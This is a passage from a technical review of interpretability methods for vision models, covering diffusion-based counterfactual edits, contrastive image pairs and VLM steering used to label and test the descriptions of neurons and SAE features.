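| 798 | water | 5.84, 5.31 | 0.81, 0.35 | 10.66, 12.83 |
| 90 | hill | 7.57, 5.89 | 0.23, 2.51 | 7.90, 15.13 |

"Water" is the best available word for the first two neurons, but ordinary pictures of water hardly activate them. The search produces pictures of a particular kind of water for each neuron, and pictures made for one water neuron don't strongly activate the others. Two other neurons respond to red sand, one apparently to piles of it and the other to larger chunks. These pictures help correct descriptions that are too broad.

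But most of these activations are far above anything in the training images, so the pictures may exaggerate what the neuron normally responds to. Augustin and colleagues also show only one concept per neuron and don't try to find every concept it responds to. A search that started from "cat" would probably never reach the cars for the neuron in Section 1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

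### Raising and lowering a neuron in a real photograph

The second use, which Augustin and colleagues call *neuron counterfactuals*, is closer to the contrastive pairs of earlier sections. The search starts from the recovered noise of a real photograph and maximises

f(x′) − w · ‖S ⊙ (x′ − x)‖²

where x is the photograph and x′ the edited version. S is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, so the second term penalises changes to the object but lets the background change freely. A similar term applies to the compressed image. To lower the neuron, the program reverses the sign of f.

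They tried this on neurons that earlier researchers had labelled *spurious*, meaning the neuron matters for recognizing a class but responds to something other than the object. One such neuron matters for recognizing fiddler crabs. Raising its activation made the sand around the crab more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. The next table gives averages over the six photographs they show for each of four neurons.

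| Class | Activation: lowered / before / raised | Class probability: lowered / before / raised |
|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 0.11 / 2.10 / 4.51 | 0.18 / 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Prairie chicken | 0.20 / 2.98 / 6.72 | 0.20 / 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Gondola | 0.30 / 1.60 / 4.49 | 0.87 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Bee | 0.53 / 4.48 / 12.27 | 0.42 / 0.71 / 0.59 |

The classifier mostly stopped recognizing crabs when the sand disappeared, even though the crabs were still there. For gondolas, a similar drop in the neuron's activation barely changed the classifier's answer. Raising the bee neuron's activation made "bee" less likely on average. So an edit can reveal what activates a neuron without showing that the classifier's prediction depends on that neuron. Even for the crabs, the fall in probability may come from other neurons that also respond to sand.

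In a related test, the search started from photographs of other things and maximised a combination of neurons linked to great white sharks. It changed the surface of the water, and the classifier then labelled a picture "great white shark" even though it still showed a fireboat and no part of a shark.

An earlier method called a feature attack, which changed pixels directly, raised the spurious neurons' activation even further. But its images showed mostly artificial patterns and usually made the class less likely. Activation was therefore a poor guide to which method explained the neuron better.

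Guided edits are especially useful for features that respond to an absence, such as the feature for empty spider webs in Section 2. Starting from a web with a spider, a search for edits that raise the activation should erase the spider, even if no one had thought to try that. But the feature has to be at least slightly active at the start, because when it is stuck at zero, small changes to the image don't affect it, so the gradient gives no direction.

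### Separating core neurons from spurious ones

The penalty on changing the object assumes that the cause lies in the background, so Augustin and colleagues also checked where in the edited images each neuron was active. They computed a heat map showing which parts of the image contributed to the neuron's activation, scaled its values to sum to 1, and added up those outside the main object's outline. A result of 1 would mean all the activation came from the background, and 0 that it all came from the object.

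| Neurons labelled spurious | Share outside the object | Neurons labelled core | Share outside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | 0.86 | Fiddler crab | 0.50 |
| American alligator | 0.83 | Prairie chicken | 0.44 |
| Prairie chicken | 0.82 | Koala | 0.33 |
| Great white shark | 0.77 | Leonberg (a dog) | 0.31 |

*Core* neurons respond to the object itself. The two groups don't overlap, which supports the earlier labels, but there are only eight neurons. The edits also raise all the scores, because the search is allowed to change only the background and so puts whatever activates the neuron there. That may be why half of the core fiddler crab neuron's activation lies outside the crab. As with the grass neuron in Section 1, a heat map shows where a neuron is active, which isn't always where the cause is.

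The paper's user study tested a different use of DiG-IN, changing a photograph until a classifier gives another answer. Thirty volunteers compared DiG-IN's edits with DVCE's on 30 randomly chosen examples where both methods had succeeded.

| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the new class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Mainly the object has changed | 73.8% | 89.1% |
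| It is the better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

This is good evidence that DiG-IN's pictures were clearer than DVCE's. But no volunteer saw a neuron counterfactual, so it doesn't show that people can use one to work out what a neuron responds to.

### Faster guided edits

DiG-IN is slow because it searches in about 20 rounds, each of which runs the whole diffusion process and then traces the gradient back through it. Two methods from October 2026 avoid this and are more practical. Neither comes with a direct comparison to DiG-IN, so it is unclear whether their edits are better.

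Zeng and colleagues' method, CLEAR, keeps the gradient but generates the image only once. It uses a flow model (Section 3), whose prediction at each step gives a direction v towards a realistic image. The classifier's gradient gives another direction, u, towards the desired class. When the two conflict, adding u unchanged can spoil the picture, but discarding the part of u that opposes v can leave the edit too weak.

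CLEAR removes more of the opposing part the more the directions conflict. It splits u into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it. If the parallel part points against v, CLEAR reduces it by the fraction

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, up to a maximum of 1

For example, let v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.1, 0.4). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.24, so β is 0.49, and CLEAR replaces u with (−0.05, 0.4). If u were (−0.3, 0.4), the cosine would be −0.6, β would be 1, and CLEAR would replace u with (0, 0.4).

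Zeng and colleagues compared the options on photographs of faces, where the edit had to change whether the classifier saw a smile.

| Opposing part of the gradient | Classifier's answer changed | Unrequested attribute changes (lower is better) | Distance from real images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 99.7% | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| Remove all of it | 95.6% | 1.63 | 3.66 |
| Reduce it by β | 99.6% | 1.30 | 2.18 |

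CLEAR also restricts the edit to the region that a heat map marks as most important for the new class, and pastes the original pixels back everywhere else. The region covers 5% of the image for smiles and 30% for animals, plus a small margin. This guarantees that nothing outside the region changes, but the heat map may pick the wrong region. Someone also has to choose the region's size, and if a feature responds to the overall light in a scene, no small region would contain what it responds to.

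Across all five tasks, CLEAR changed the classifier's answer for 99.6% to 100% of the images, and it ran 58 times as fast as DiME. But an earlier method, RCSB, made fewer unrequested changes to smiles and more realistic pictures of animals. CLEAR's calculation should also work with a feature's activation in place of the classifier's output, but Zeng and colleagues tested only class decisions.

### Changing one latent and drawing the result

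The other new method does without the gradient. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained diffusion models to draw an image from the list of numbers that a vision model such as CLIP computes for it. An edit with their method, DiDAE, has three steps:

1. The vision model turns the photograph into a list z, and an SAE or a similar tool finds how active each feature is in it.
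2. The program moves one feature from its activation c to c′, the highest or lowest value found in a set of ordinary images. The new list is z′ = z + (c′ − c)v, where v is the direction that belongs to the feature.
3. The diffusion model draws a picture from z′, reusing noise recovered from the photograph so that the rest of the scene stays similar.

This suits SAE latents well, because the program can activate a latent that was at zero. Stopping at values found in ordinary images also avoids the extreme activations that DiG-IN's pictures produce. In a synthetic test on images that each contained about four three-digit numbers, switching off one latent removed only the matching number.

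Bender and colleagues measured how many things an edit changed. A separate model, the *oracle*, rates each image on two properties, such as how blond and how male a face looks. If Δ is the list of changes in these d ratings, the *sparsity* of the edit is

(√d − ‖Δ‖₁/‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes and ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With two properties, an edit that changes only one scores 1, and an edit that changes both equally scores 0. The measure is strict, since an edit whose side effect is a quarter as large as its main effect scores only 0.49. But it can't detect a change in anything that the oracle doesn't rate.

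They counted an edit as successful if it changed the answers of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, because much adversarial noise works on only one network. The next table compares DiDAE with SCE, the strongest of the gradient-based methods they tested. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Successful edits: DiDAE | Successful edits: SCE | Sparsity: DiDAE | Sparsity: SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
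| Synthetic squares | 81.9 | 92.1 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Faces | 58.9 | 96.5 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| Tissue samples | 58.3 | 43.0 | 31.5 | 16.3 |

On faces, DiDAE changed one property at a time more often than SCE but failed far more often to change the classifier's answer, partly because the classifier used both hair colour and sex, so changing only one left the other supporting the old answer. The sparsity comparison is also biased towards DiDAE, because its directions and the oracle came from the same labels. SCE's success rate is inflated too, because many of its edits painted masks and textures on the faces, and these images fooled both networks even though they no longer looked like photographs. Agreement between two networks therefore doesn't rule out adversarial changes.

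DiDAE made about 14 edited faces per second, while SCE took 50 seconds to make one. That speed let Bender and colleagues search an existing SAE with 6,144 latents for those that affect a particular classifier. They first estimated which edits should change the classifier's answer, then generated the edited images, ran the real classifier on them, and checked that the intended latent had moved in the right direction.

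These checks made a large difference. For a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, the training images had been filtered so that a jet of water revealed the answer. The water-jet latent was expected to change the classifier's answer 444 times. It did so 109 times in the finished pictures, and in 92 of these the latent had moved as intended. For a latent automatically labeled "hertfordshire", the count fell from 309 expected changes to 4.

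The pairs also showed that some labels were wrong. In a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, a latent labelled "tracks" stood for a central view down a receding railway line, not for rails anywhere in the picture. Another latent, labelled "bin", changed the body of the car.

The method worked less well on these varied photographs than on faces or squares. Far fewer of the expected changes appeared in the finished pictures, and the edits for "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene, sometimes leaving no railway car. Bender and colleagues suspect this is because the generator has to jump between very different kinds of scene, but they haven't tested it. Some latents that passed the checks still had no clear meaning.

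### Trying many edits and ranking them

A simpler approach is to describe edits in words but try many of them. DiffEx, a method by Kazimi and colleagues, shows a VLM a few images from a domain, such as faces or birds, and asks for a long list of attributes arranged from general to specific. An editing model adds each general attribute to a set of sample images, and the program averages the classifier's scores on the results. It keeps the highest-scoring attributes and tries their subtypes, such as particular styles of beard, keeping a subtype only if it raises the score further.

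This approach revealed some effects that a person might not have thought to test. Adding a collar made a classifier more likely to classify an animal as a dog. Changing a face's lip colour or adding a hairband had little effect alone, but doing both shifted an age classifier's output strongly towards "young". A search that drops weak attributes early can easily miss such pairs, for the reason given in Section 2.

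Every result already has a name, which is an advantage over guided edits. Kazimi and colleagues asked 35 people to pick the attribute that an edited picture of a bird illustrated. They chose correctly 88% of the time with DiffEx, 77% with StylEx and 53% with a heat map. But the DiffEx group saw the attribute's name next to the picture, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the edits. In another study, 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, and the average was only about 3.2 out of 5. An attribute can also rank highly because the editor changed something else along with it.

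In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) choose candidate edits by comparing labelled photographs instead. For a driving scene that a classifier labels "stop", their program finds the most similar scene labelled "move" and works out the smallest overall change, in objects added, removed or replaced, that would turn the first scene into the second. A replacement counts as a larger change when the two concepts are further apart in WordNet, a database of word meanings. An inpainting model then makes the edits one by one until the classifier's label changes.

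Their overall ranking counts how often each edit appears in these sets, not how much it changes the classifier's output. It therefore ranks differences between the classes, so an object that merely accompanies the real cause can come near the top. Because the edits accumulate, the last one before the answer changes isn't necessarily the cause either.

For the convolutional networks that Spanos and colleagues tested, the edits succeeded 84.8% to 88.9% of the time, and image quality fell as edits accumulated. They conclude that these networks don't reason with human concepts, since VLMs changed their answers almost every time. They may be right, but the networks may also have reacted to the loss of image quality. The method needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. This is its main advantage for commercial models, but it doesn't help someone studying an internal feature.

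### Working out which change mattered

A guided edit produces two pictures and a difference in activation between them. If the sand has become brighter, the horizon has moved and a shadow has disappeared, that difference reflects the combined effect of all three changes, and someone still has to decide what to write in the description. Spanos and colleagues describe a diffusion model that adds a blob resembling a bus. A viewer may conclude that buses matter to the classifier, when it may only have reacted to the altered pixels.

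The search also does little to keep out things that often appear alongside the real cause. When it draws a web to increase a web feature's activation, the generator may add a spider too. The spider doesn't lower the activation, so only the penalty for changing the picture counts against it.

One reply is that a guided edit only has to suggest the right idea. The researcher can list everything that changed, make a separate edit for each item, and apply the checks and controls from Section 4. If removing the sand alone accounts for nearly all of the activation difference, the researcher can leave the horizon and the shadow out of the description. This requires a second round of editing and testing, but the list contains a cause that nobody had guessed.

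Repetition also helps, because a change that appears in every guided edit of a feature is a better candidate than one that appears in two out of ten. Bender and colleagues relied on this when they used their edits to retrain classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In one version, an unbiased classifier judged each edit separately, and in another, a person looked at all the image pairs for one direction and gave a single verdict. On the synthetic squares, both versions removed about 80% of the classifier's remaining errors. On faces, the improvement was 33% with separate judgments but 21% with a single verdict, because the edits for one direction didn't all change the same thing.

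The limits of the generator are harder to overcome. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn one breed of spaniel into another, the Clumber, Stable Diffusion didn't associate the name with dogs and drew a human. The search restored the background but never produced the right dog. This failure is obvious when the target is a named class, but a search on an unlabelled feature may settle on the nearest thing the generator can draw, and nothing in the picture will show that a better match is missing. A researcher can at least compare the feature's activation on the edited images with its activation on the top-activating images. If the guided edits never come close, the generator probably can't draw the real cause.

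Real photographs provide another check. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to generate pictures on which a CLIP classifier was confident and a second classifier wasn't. The CLIP classifier labeled a spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon" and a bar in outer space a "space bar". They then searched a large collection of web images for similar scenes. They found many photographs of spoons on wooden tables that produced the same mistake, so the mistake can't be an artifact of the generator. They found only a few such images for the bar in space.

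## Do contrasting images lead to more accurate descriptions?

After a guided edit, a person still has to describe how the two images differ. A vision-language model can do this too, when prompted to compare images that activate a feature with similar images that don't. To test whether this produces more accurate descriptions, researchers first need a way to score them.

### Drawing pictures from a description

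If a description is right, pictures that fit it should activate the feature. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a standard test:

1. A text-to-image model draws a set of pictures from the description.
2. The vision model processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the program records the feature's activation on each.
3. The program compares the two sets of activations.

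They compare the activations on the generated pictures with those on the control photographs in two ways. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the share of all possible pairs of one generated picture and one control photograph in which the generated picture has the higher activation. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.5. The *MAD* is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Bouanani and colleagues use the AUC together with *Diffusion Mean Activation* (DMA), which is the average activation on the generated pictures divided by the highest activation on any image in the dataset.

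Suppose a feature's activations are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on four drawn pictures and 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.55 on four control photographs, and its highest activation in the dataset is 1. The drawn picture has the higher activation in 15 of the 16 pairings, so the AUC is 0.94. The MAD is (0.65 − 0.21)/0.24, or about 1.8, and the DMA is 0.65.

Kopf and colleagues checked their test on the output neurons of four image classifiers, where the right description is the name of the class. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the true names and 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names. This shows that the test can reject a completely wrong description, but not that it can distinguish "spider" from "spider web", which is the harder problem here.

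Kopf and colleagues then tested existing labelling methods on neurons in the second-to-last layer of six models. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95, but MILAN scored only 0.44 to 0.65. MILAN often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can't easily draw. Kopf and colleagues think the low scores partly reflect the quality of the descriptions, since an explanation should be easy to understand. But a neuron may in fact respond to white areas, in which case the score is low because of the generator's limitations.

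### What each score misses

A description gets a high DMA score if everything it covers activates the feature strongly, so DMA doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow. For the neuron in Section 1 that responds to pets, pictures of dogs would activate it as strongly as pictures of pets in general, so "dog" would score as well as "pet".

The AUC has the same limitation, and it also tends to give high scores to descriptions that are slightly wrong. Few random photographs contain anything like a spider or a web. If a web feature activates weakly on pictures of spiders, but more strongly than on random photographs, "spider" can get an AUC close to 1. *LINE*, whose removal edits Section 1 mentioned, avoids using the AUC to choose labels partly for this reason. It reports that many labels reach the top of the scale, where the AUC can no longer rank them, and that neither the AUC nor the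 MAD passes all of the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues proposed for such scores.

A third measure, the *simulation correlation score* (SCS), needs no generated pictures. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rates how well the description matches each of many real photographs, and the SCS is the correlation between these ratings and the feature's activations. This does penalise "dog", because the feature also activates on photographs of cats, which match "dog" poorly. But a correlation can't separate two things that always appear together, for the reason given in Section 1. SigLIP's mistakes also affect the score. If SigLIP rates a photograph of an empty web as a good match for "spider", the wrong description scores higher than it should.

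All three measures are useful for comparing methods across hundreds of features, but edited photographs are still a better test of any one description.

### Finding a similar image that does not activate the feature

Labelling features using contrasts goes back to FALCON, a 2023 method. It collected one set of labels from images that activated a feature strongly and another from similar images that activated it weakly, then deleted every label that appeared in both. According to Bouanani and colleagues, this is too crude because a label can be partly relevant. Only about 20% of individual neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, so the method used groups of features instead, which required searching through many combinations. When Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to test FALCON on neurons in an image classifier, its AUC was around 0.5, no better than chance.

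Bouanani and colleagues kept the contrasts but applied them to single features. Their program pairs each top-activating image x⁺ with another image x⁻ from the dataset. It chooses x⁻ from the images on which the feature's activation is below its average, picking the one most similar to x⁺ according to CLIP. A photograph of a cat in a carton might be paired with one of a cat on a sofa. The contrasts are therefore retrieved real photographs, not edited images.

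The program first uses the pairs to suggest labels. It arranges nine top-activating images in one grid and their nine partners in another, and gives both to a VLM. The VLM's task is to name exactly three visual concepts, of at most four words each, that appear in every image of the first grid and are absent from the second. For comparison, the VLM also labels each feature from the first grid alone.

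The team tried this on the 200 most active latents of an SAE trained on CLIP, which gave 600 labels. An average of 529 labels were distinct when the VLM saw both grids, compared with 390 when it saw only the top-activating images. One latent's top images showed women in various settings, and the contrasting images paired with them mostly showed men. When the VLM also saw the contrasting images, its labels reliably mentioned women instead of what the people were doing.

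More varied labels are not necessarily more accurate, since wild guesses would also vary. The SCS is better evidence of accuracy. It rose significantly for all but one of the VLMs the team tested, with the largest gain, over 18%, for InternVL3-38B. The labels also matched the top images 1.0% better and the partners 0.6% worse, but these changes are small, and the team used CLIP both to choose the partners and to measure the match.

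### Subtracting what the two images share

The pairs can also be used to choose among candidate labels. SemanticLens, an earlier method, averages the CLIP embeddings of the top-activating images and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to that average. If most of those images show cats, it will tend to pick "cat" even when the feature responds to cartons.

Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), the method that Bouanani and colleagues propose, first removes what each image has in common with its partner. Let p be CLIP's list for the top-activating image and q its list for the partner, both scaled to length 1. CSP replaces p with

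v = p − γ⟨p, q⟩q

where ⟨p, q⟩ measures how similar the two lists are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. CSP then adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and chooses the label that is most similar to the total.

The paper explains this with a simple linear model of the carton feature. Suppose CLIP used only two numbers, the first for cartons and the second for cats. A cat in a carton might be p = (0.6, 0.8), and a cat on its own q = (0, 1). Without subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6, so "cat" wins. Since ⟨p, q⟩ is 0.8, full subtraction gives

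v = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0)

and "carton" wins. With γ = 0.5, v is (0.6, 0.4), which is still enough for "carton" to win. In reality the directions for two concepts usually overlap a little, so removing the cat also removes a bit of the carton. The partner may also contain a sofa, and subtracting the sofa distorts the result further. That is why the method has an adjustable γ.

### How much the contrasts helped

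The team compared CSP with three other ways of choosing a label, SemanticLens, CLIP-Dissect, and Linear Explanations. The last of these fits a feature's activations over their whole range, not just the top. They used the 200 most active features in each of two ResNet classifiers and two SAEs trained on CLIP. Each method chose from a fixed list of class names, from that list plus labels a VLM suggested from top-activating images, or from that list plus labels the VLM suggested from both grids. The table gives averages over the four sets of features, and the last two columns are for labels from both grids.

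| Method | DMA: fixed list | DMA: plus labels from top images | DMA: plus labels from both grids | AUC | SCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 0.85 | 24.8% |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 0.88 | 28.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 0.88 | 25.1% |
| CSP | 40.9% | 43.9% | 45.0% | 0.90 | 25.7% |

Averaged over all the settings, CSP's DMA was, in relative terms, 14.02% higher than SemanticLens's, 10.62% higher than Linear Explanations' and 6.00% higher than CLIP-Dissect's. The lead over CLIP-Dissect is only about 2.5 percentage points, though it is statistically significant with the fixed list. CSP and Linear Explanations were level on AUC until the VLM's contrastive labels gave CSP a lead of 0.02. Linear Explanations had the highest SCS throughout, as expected of a method that fits the whole range of activations.

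Contrasts helped more in choosing the label than in prompting the VLM. Giving CSP VLM labels raised its DMA by 3.0 points, and getting them from both grids instead of one added another 1.1, so a better vocabulary mattered more here than contrasts in the prompt. When contrasts were used to choose the label, the DMA for the ResNet-50 features rose steadily from 28.2% at γ = 0, which removes nothing, to 34.4% at γ = 1. The method of subtraction also mattered, since subtracting each label's score against the partners from its score against the top images, a milder version of what FALCON did, reached only 29.6%.

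Even the better labels are often far from complete. One neuron in ResNet-101 activates on scenery with several trees, and its retrieved contrasts show grass, mountains and snow. From labels based on top images alone, CSP chose "cedar of Lebanon", with a DMA of 0.07. When the VLM was also given the contrasts, CSP chose "natural forest setting", which raised the DMA to 0.25. Images generated from the new label still produce only a quarter of the neuron's highest activation, so the neuron may respond to something more specific than the label describes.

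### How an elephant became a tree

Contrasts can also make a good label worse. For a latent that responds to elephants, SemanticLens and the other methods without contrasts gave the label "elephant", while CSP gave "elephant tree", which is a plant. The partners showed other animals from the places where elephants live, so subtracting them removed both the background and what elephants share with other animals. The closest label to what remained was "elephant tree". With γ = 0.5, CSP labeled the latent "African elephant".

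The method assumes that a partner image contains the things that usually appear with a concept, but no part of the concept. An image of another animal breaks this assumption, because being an animal is part of being an elephant. A landscape with no animals would have been a better contrast, but a photograph of a rhinoceros probably has a higher CLIP similarity to one of an elephant.

The opposite problem arises when a feature needs two things at once. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a feature for a cat in a carton whose partners all show cats. CSP would remove the cat and choose "carton", although an empty carton might not activate the feature at all. Section 2 described the same mistake for someone who makes only one kind of edit. Contrasting images of empty cartons would reveal the mistake, but the program keeps only the most similar image for each top image, so it may never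 pick one.

A study of skin photographs showed that overly similar partners also cause problems. The team used GPT-5.2 as the VLM to label 64 latents of an SAE trained on a model that recognizes melanoma, a skin cancer. They had no generator that could produce such photographs, so they could measure only the SCS, using a model trained on skin images instead of SigLIP.

| Method | Names of diagnoses only | Plus labels from top images | Plus labels from both grids |
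|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 18.3% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5% | 22.8% | 22.9% |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.2% | 18.1% | 21.6% |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 25.3% |

Photographs of skin look much alike, and the average similarity between the top images and their partners was 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a list of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. This removes over 70% of the original length, along with much relevant information. With γ = 0.5, the remaining length is 0.56.

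Labels from both grids improved every method here, by an average of 35% over the names of the diagnoses, while labels from top images alone gave an average improvement of 13%. Much of the 35% average comes from CSP, which started from a very low score. CSP with γ = 0.5 ended with the highest score, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain because each average has a standard error of more than 2 points. That value of γ was also the best of ten the team tried on the same latents.

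One latent shows why contrasting images are useful in medicine. Several methods labelled it "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The contrasting images were close-ups of the same kind, so CSP rejected that label and selected "longitudinal nail streaks", which describes the patient.

### Retrieved or generated contrasts?

Bouanani and colleagues say that a small or specialised dataset may not contain a suitable contrasting image, and they leave making such images with a diffusion model to future work. Their results are therefore evidence only for contrasting images retrieved from a dataset.

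A retrieved contrast is a real photograph with no editing artifacts, and its weak activation of the feature is known from the start. But it differs from the top-activating image in many ways, and someone has to work out which difference matters. With an edited image, the researcher knows which difference was intended but still has to measure the activation. Retrieved contrasts are therefore well suited to suggesting a description, and edited images to testing one. A generator can also produce combinations that are rare in photographs, such as an empty carton with the same background as the cat image.

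*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It makes contrasts by changing the feature instead of the image. The method takes the vision model's internal activity for a photograph, raises or lowers one SAE latent where it is most active, and uses a decoder to turn the altered activity back into a picture. If raising a latent turns a bird's tail white, the latent probably has to do with white tails. The study also used real images as contrasts, but these were the images with the lowest activation, not close matches for those with the highest.

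To score each kind of evidence, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a VLM, the evidence and two new photographs, and asked which photograph activated the latent more. The vision model represented the two photographs similarly, but the latent's activation on one was less than 15% of its activation on the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered two vision models and four datasets, with 1,000 latents and 5,000 pairs of photographs for each combination of model and dataset. The first three columns are for the vision model DINOv3, and the last is an average over all eight combinations.

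| Evidence | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description based on top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top images and generated contrasts | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top images and real low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

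Real contrasting images raised the average by 5.0 points, compared with 0.8 for generated ones. The generated images still added a point when the VLM already had the real ones, and they did so in seven of the eight combinations, so the two kinds seem to contain somewhat different information.

The generated contrasts were at a disadvantage, however, because many of them showed the VLM a misleading change. When Gu and colleagues ran the finished pictures through the vision model again, the latent had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The test may also favour real contrasts because the VLM had to judge real photographs.

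In a smaller experiment on 200 latents for birds, the VLM wrote a one-sentence description and then answered from that sentence alone. Its accuracy was 62.9% with descriptions based only on top images, 64.7% when it had also seen generated contrasts, 67.3% with real contrasts and 67.1% with both. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Real contrasts therefore probably made the descriptions more accurate, but the benefit of generated ones is too small to be sure of. With both kinds of contrast, the VLM reached 72.9% when it could look at the images themselves, so its one-sentence descriptions left out much of what it had learned from them.

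This experiment doesn't show whether it is better to use closely matched photographs or images edited with a diffusion model, because it included neither. A fair comparison would give the same VLM both kinds of contrast for the same top-activating images, then test the resulting descriptions on photographs that weren't used for either contrast.

### Asking a model what it sees

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, March 2026) presents an alternative that needs no contrasting images and, in its basic form, no photographs. It uses a VLM, in which a vision model passes its internal activity to a language model. The researchers give the VLM a plain white image, add one SAE feature's direction to the vision model's activity at every position (*steering*), and ask the language model to describe what is highlighted. If the feature stands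 for spider webs, the language model should describe something like a web.

The team compared descriptions produced by steering the VLM with descriptions based on five top-activating images, each with a heatmap showing where the feature was active. They also combined the two methods by steering the VLM while it processed those images. The table gives results for a middle layer of the vision model in each of two VLMs. Synthetic activation is the feature's average activation on images generated from the description. Unlike DMA, it isn't divided by the highest activation.

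| Method | Gemma 3: AUC | Gemma 3: synthetic activation | InternVL3: AUC | InternVL3: synthetic activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Top-activating images | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Both together | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Steering alone worked worse than using top-activating images, but combining the two worked better than either. Steering also improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. When the team replaced the feature's direction with a random one of the same length, the AUC fell to 0.44 and the synthetic activation fell almost to zero, so the descriptions depend on the feature. This control matters because the largest language model described a bird in flight when shown the white image without steering.

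Steering may avoid some of the mistakes caused by things that often appear together. For one feature, the VLM described a bird on a branch among blossoms from the top images, while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. The team looked at the 300 features for which steering and top images differed most in how well the description matched the feature's active regions. In InternVL3, steering described a background for 125 of them (42%) where the top images with heatmaps led to a description of an animal. The number fell to 19 when the program hid the inactive parts of the images instead. The combined method still named an animal for 117 of the features, which suggests that the photographs brought back most of the bias. Steering's own count was zero, but only because its descriptions defined which features counted as backgrounds. The comparison also covers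 only the features with the largest disagreement, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

Steering shows how a feature affects the rest of the model, not what activates it (Section 2). The two usually match, but a feature could respond to webs and still make the language model produce text about spiders. Image edits could test for this. Agreement between the methods is also a good sign, because descriptions based on top images tended to have higher AUC and synthetic activation the more they resembled the descriptions from steering.

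### When one generator both suggests and tests a description

A program that improves a description by testing it on generated pictures can settle on a description that scores well but is wrong. *LINE* uses this method. A language model suggests a label, the diffusion model SDXL draws five pictures of it, and the program records the feature's average activation as the label's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to suggest another label. After ten rounds and a final summary, the program selects the label with the highest score. On CoSy, which also uses SDXL, *LINE*'s AUC averaged 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect.

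*LINE* compares about 21 labels for each feature, so luck can inflate the highest score. If all the labels were equally good and a feature's activation varied from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over five pictures would have a standard deviation of 0.09. The highest of 21 such averages would typically be about 0.17 too high. Testing the top-scoring label on new pictures removes this error.

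Generating new pictures for the test doesn't correct for the generator's biases. If SDXL nearly always draws a web behind a spider, the label "spider" will score well for a web feature in both the search and the test. Using different generators for the two steps is a better check. When *LINE* used FLUX for the search and CoSy still used SDXL, the scores dropped but stayed above those of the rival methods. On a version of the SCS, which uses real photographs, the choice of generator for the search made no difference. The shared generator therefore inflated the scores, but it doesn't account for the whole lead over the rival methods.

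The scores on real photographs also change the comparison in some cases. For a ResNet-50 trained to recognize scenes, *LINE* had a higher AUC than Describe-and-Dissect, a rival method (0.94 to 0.84), but Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions had a correlation with the activations more than 1.5 times as high as *LINE*'s. Over all the models combined, though, *LINE* had the highest correlation.

Contrastive pairs carry the same risk. If an editor tends to remove webs along with spiders (Section 4), a VLM that compares the edited images with the originals may describe a web feature as "spider", and further edits by the same editor will seem to confirm that description. The test should therefore include some real photographs, such as ones of empty webs.

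### Descriptions of untrained networks

A labelling method can also produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

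The paper collects similar results from AI, where researchers have obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights using heat maps, SAEs and even methods that intervene on a network's internal activity. In the paper's own example, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its internal values still correlated with whether the review was positive.

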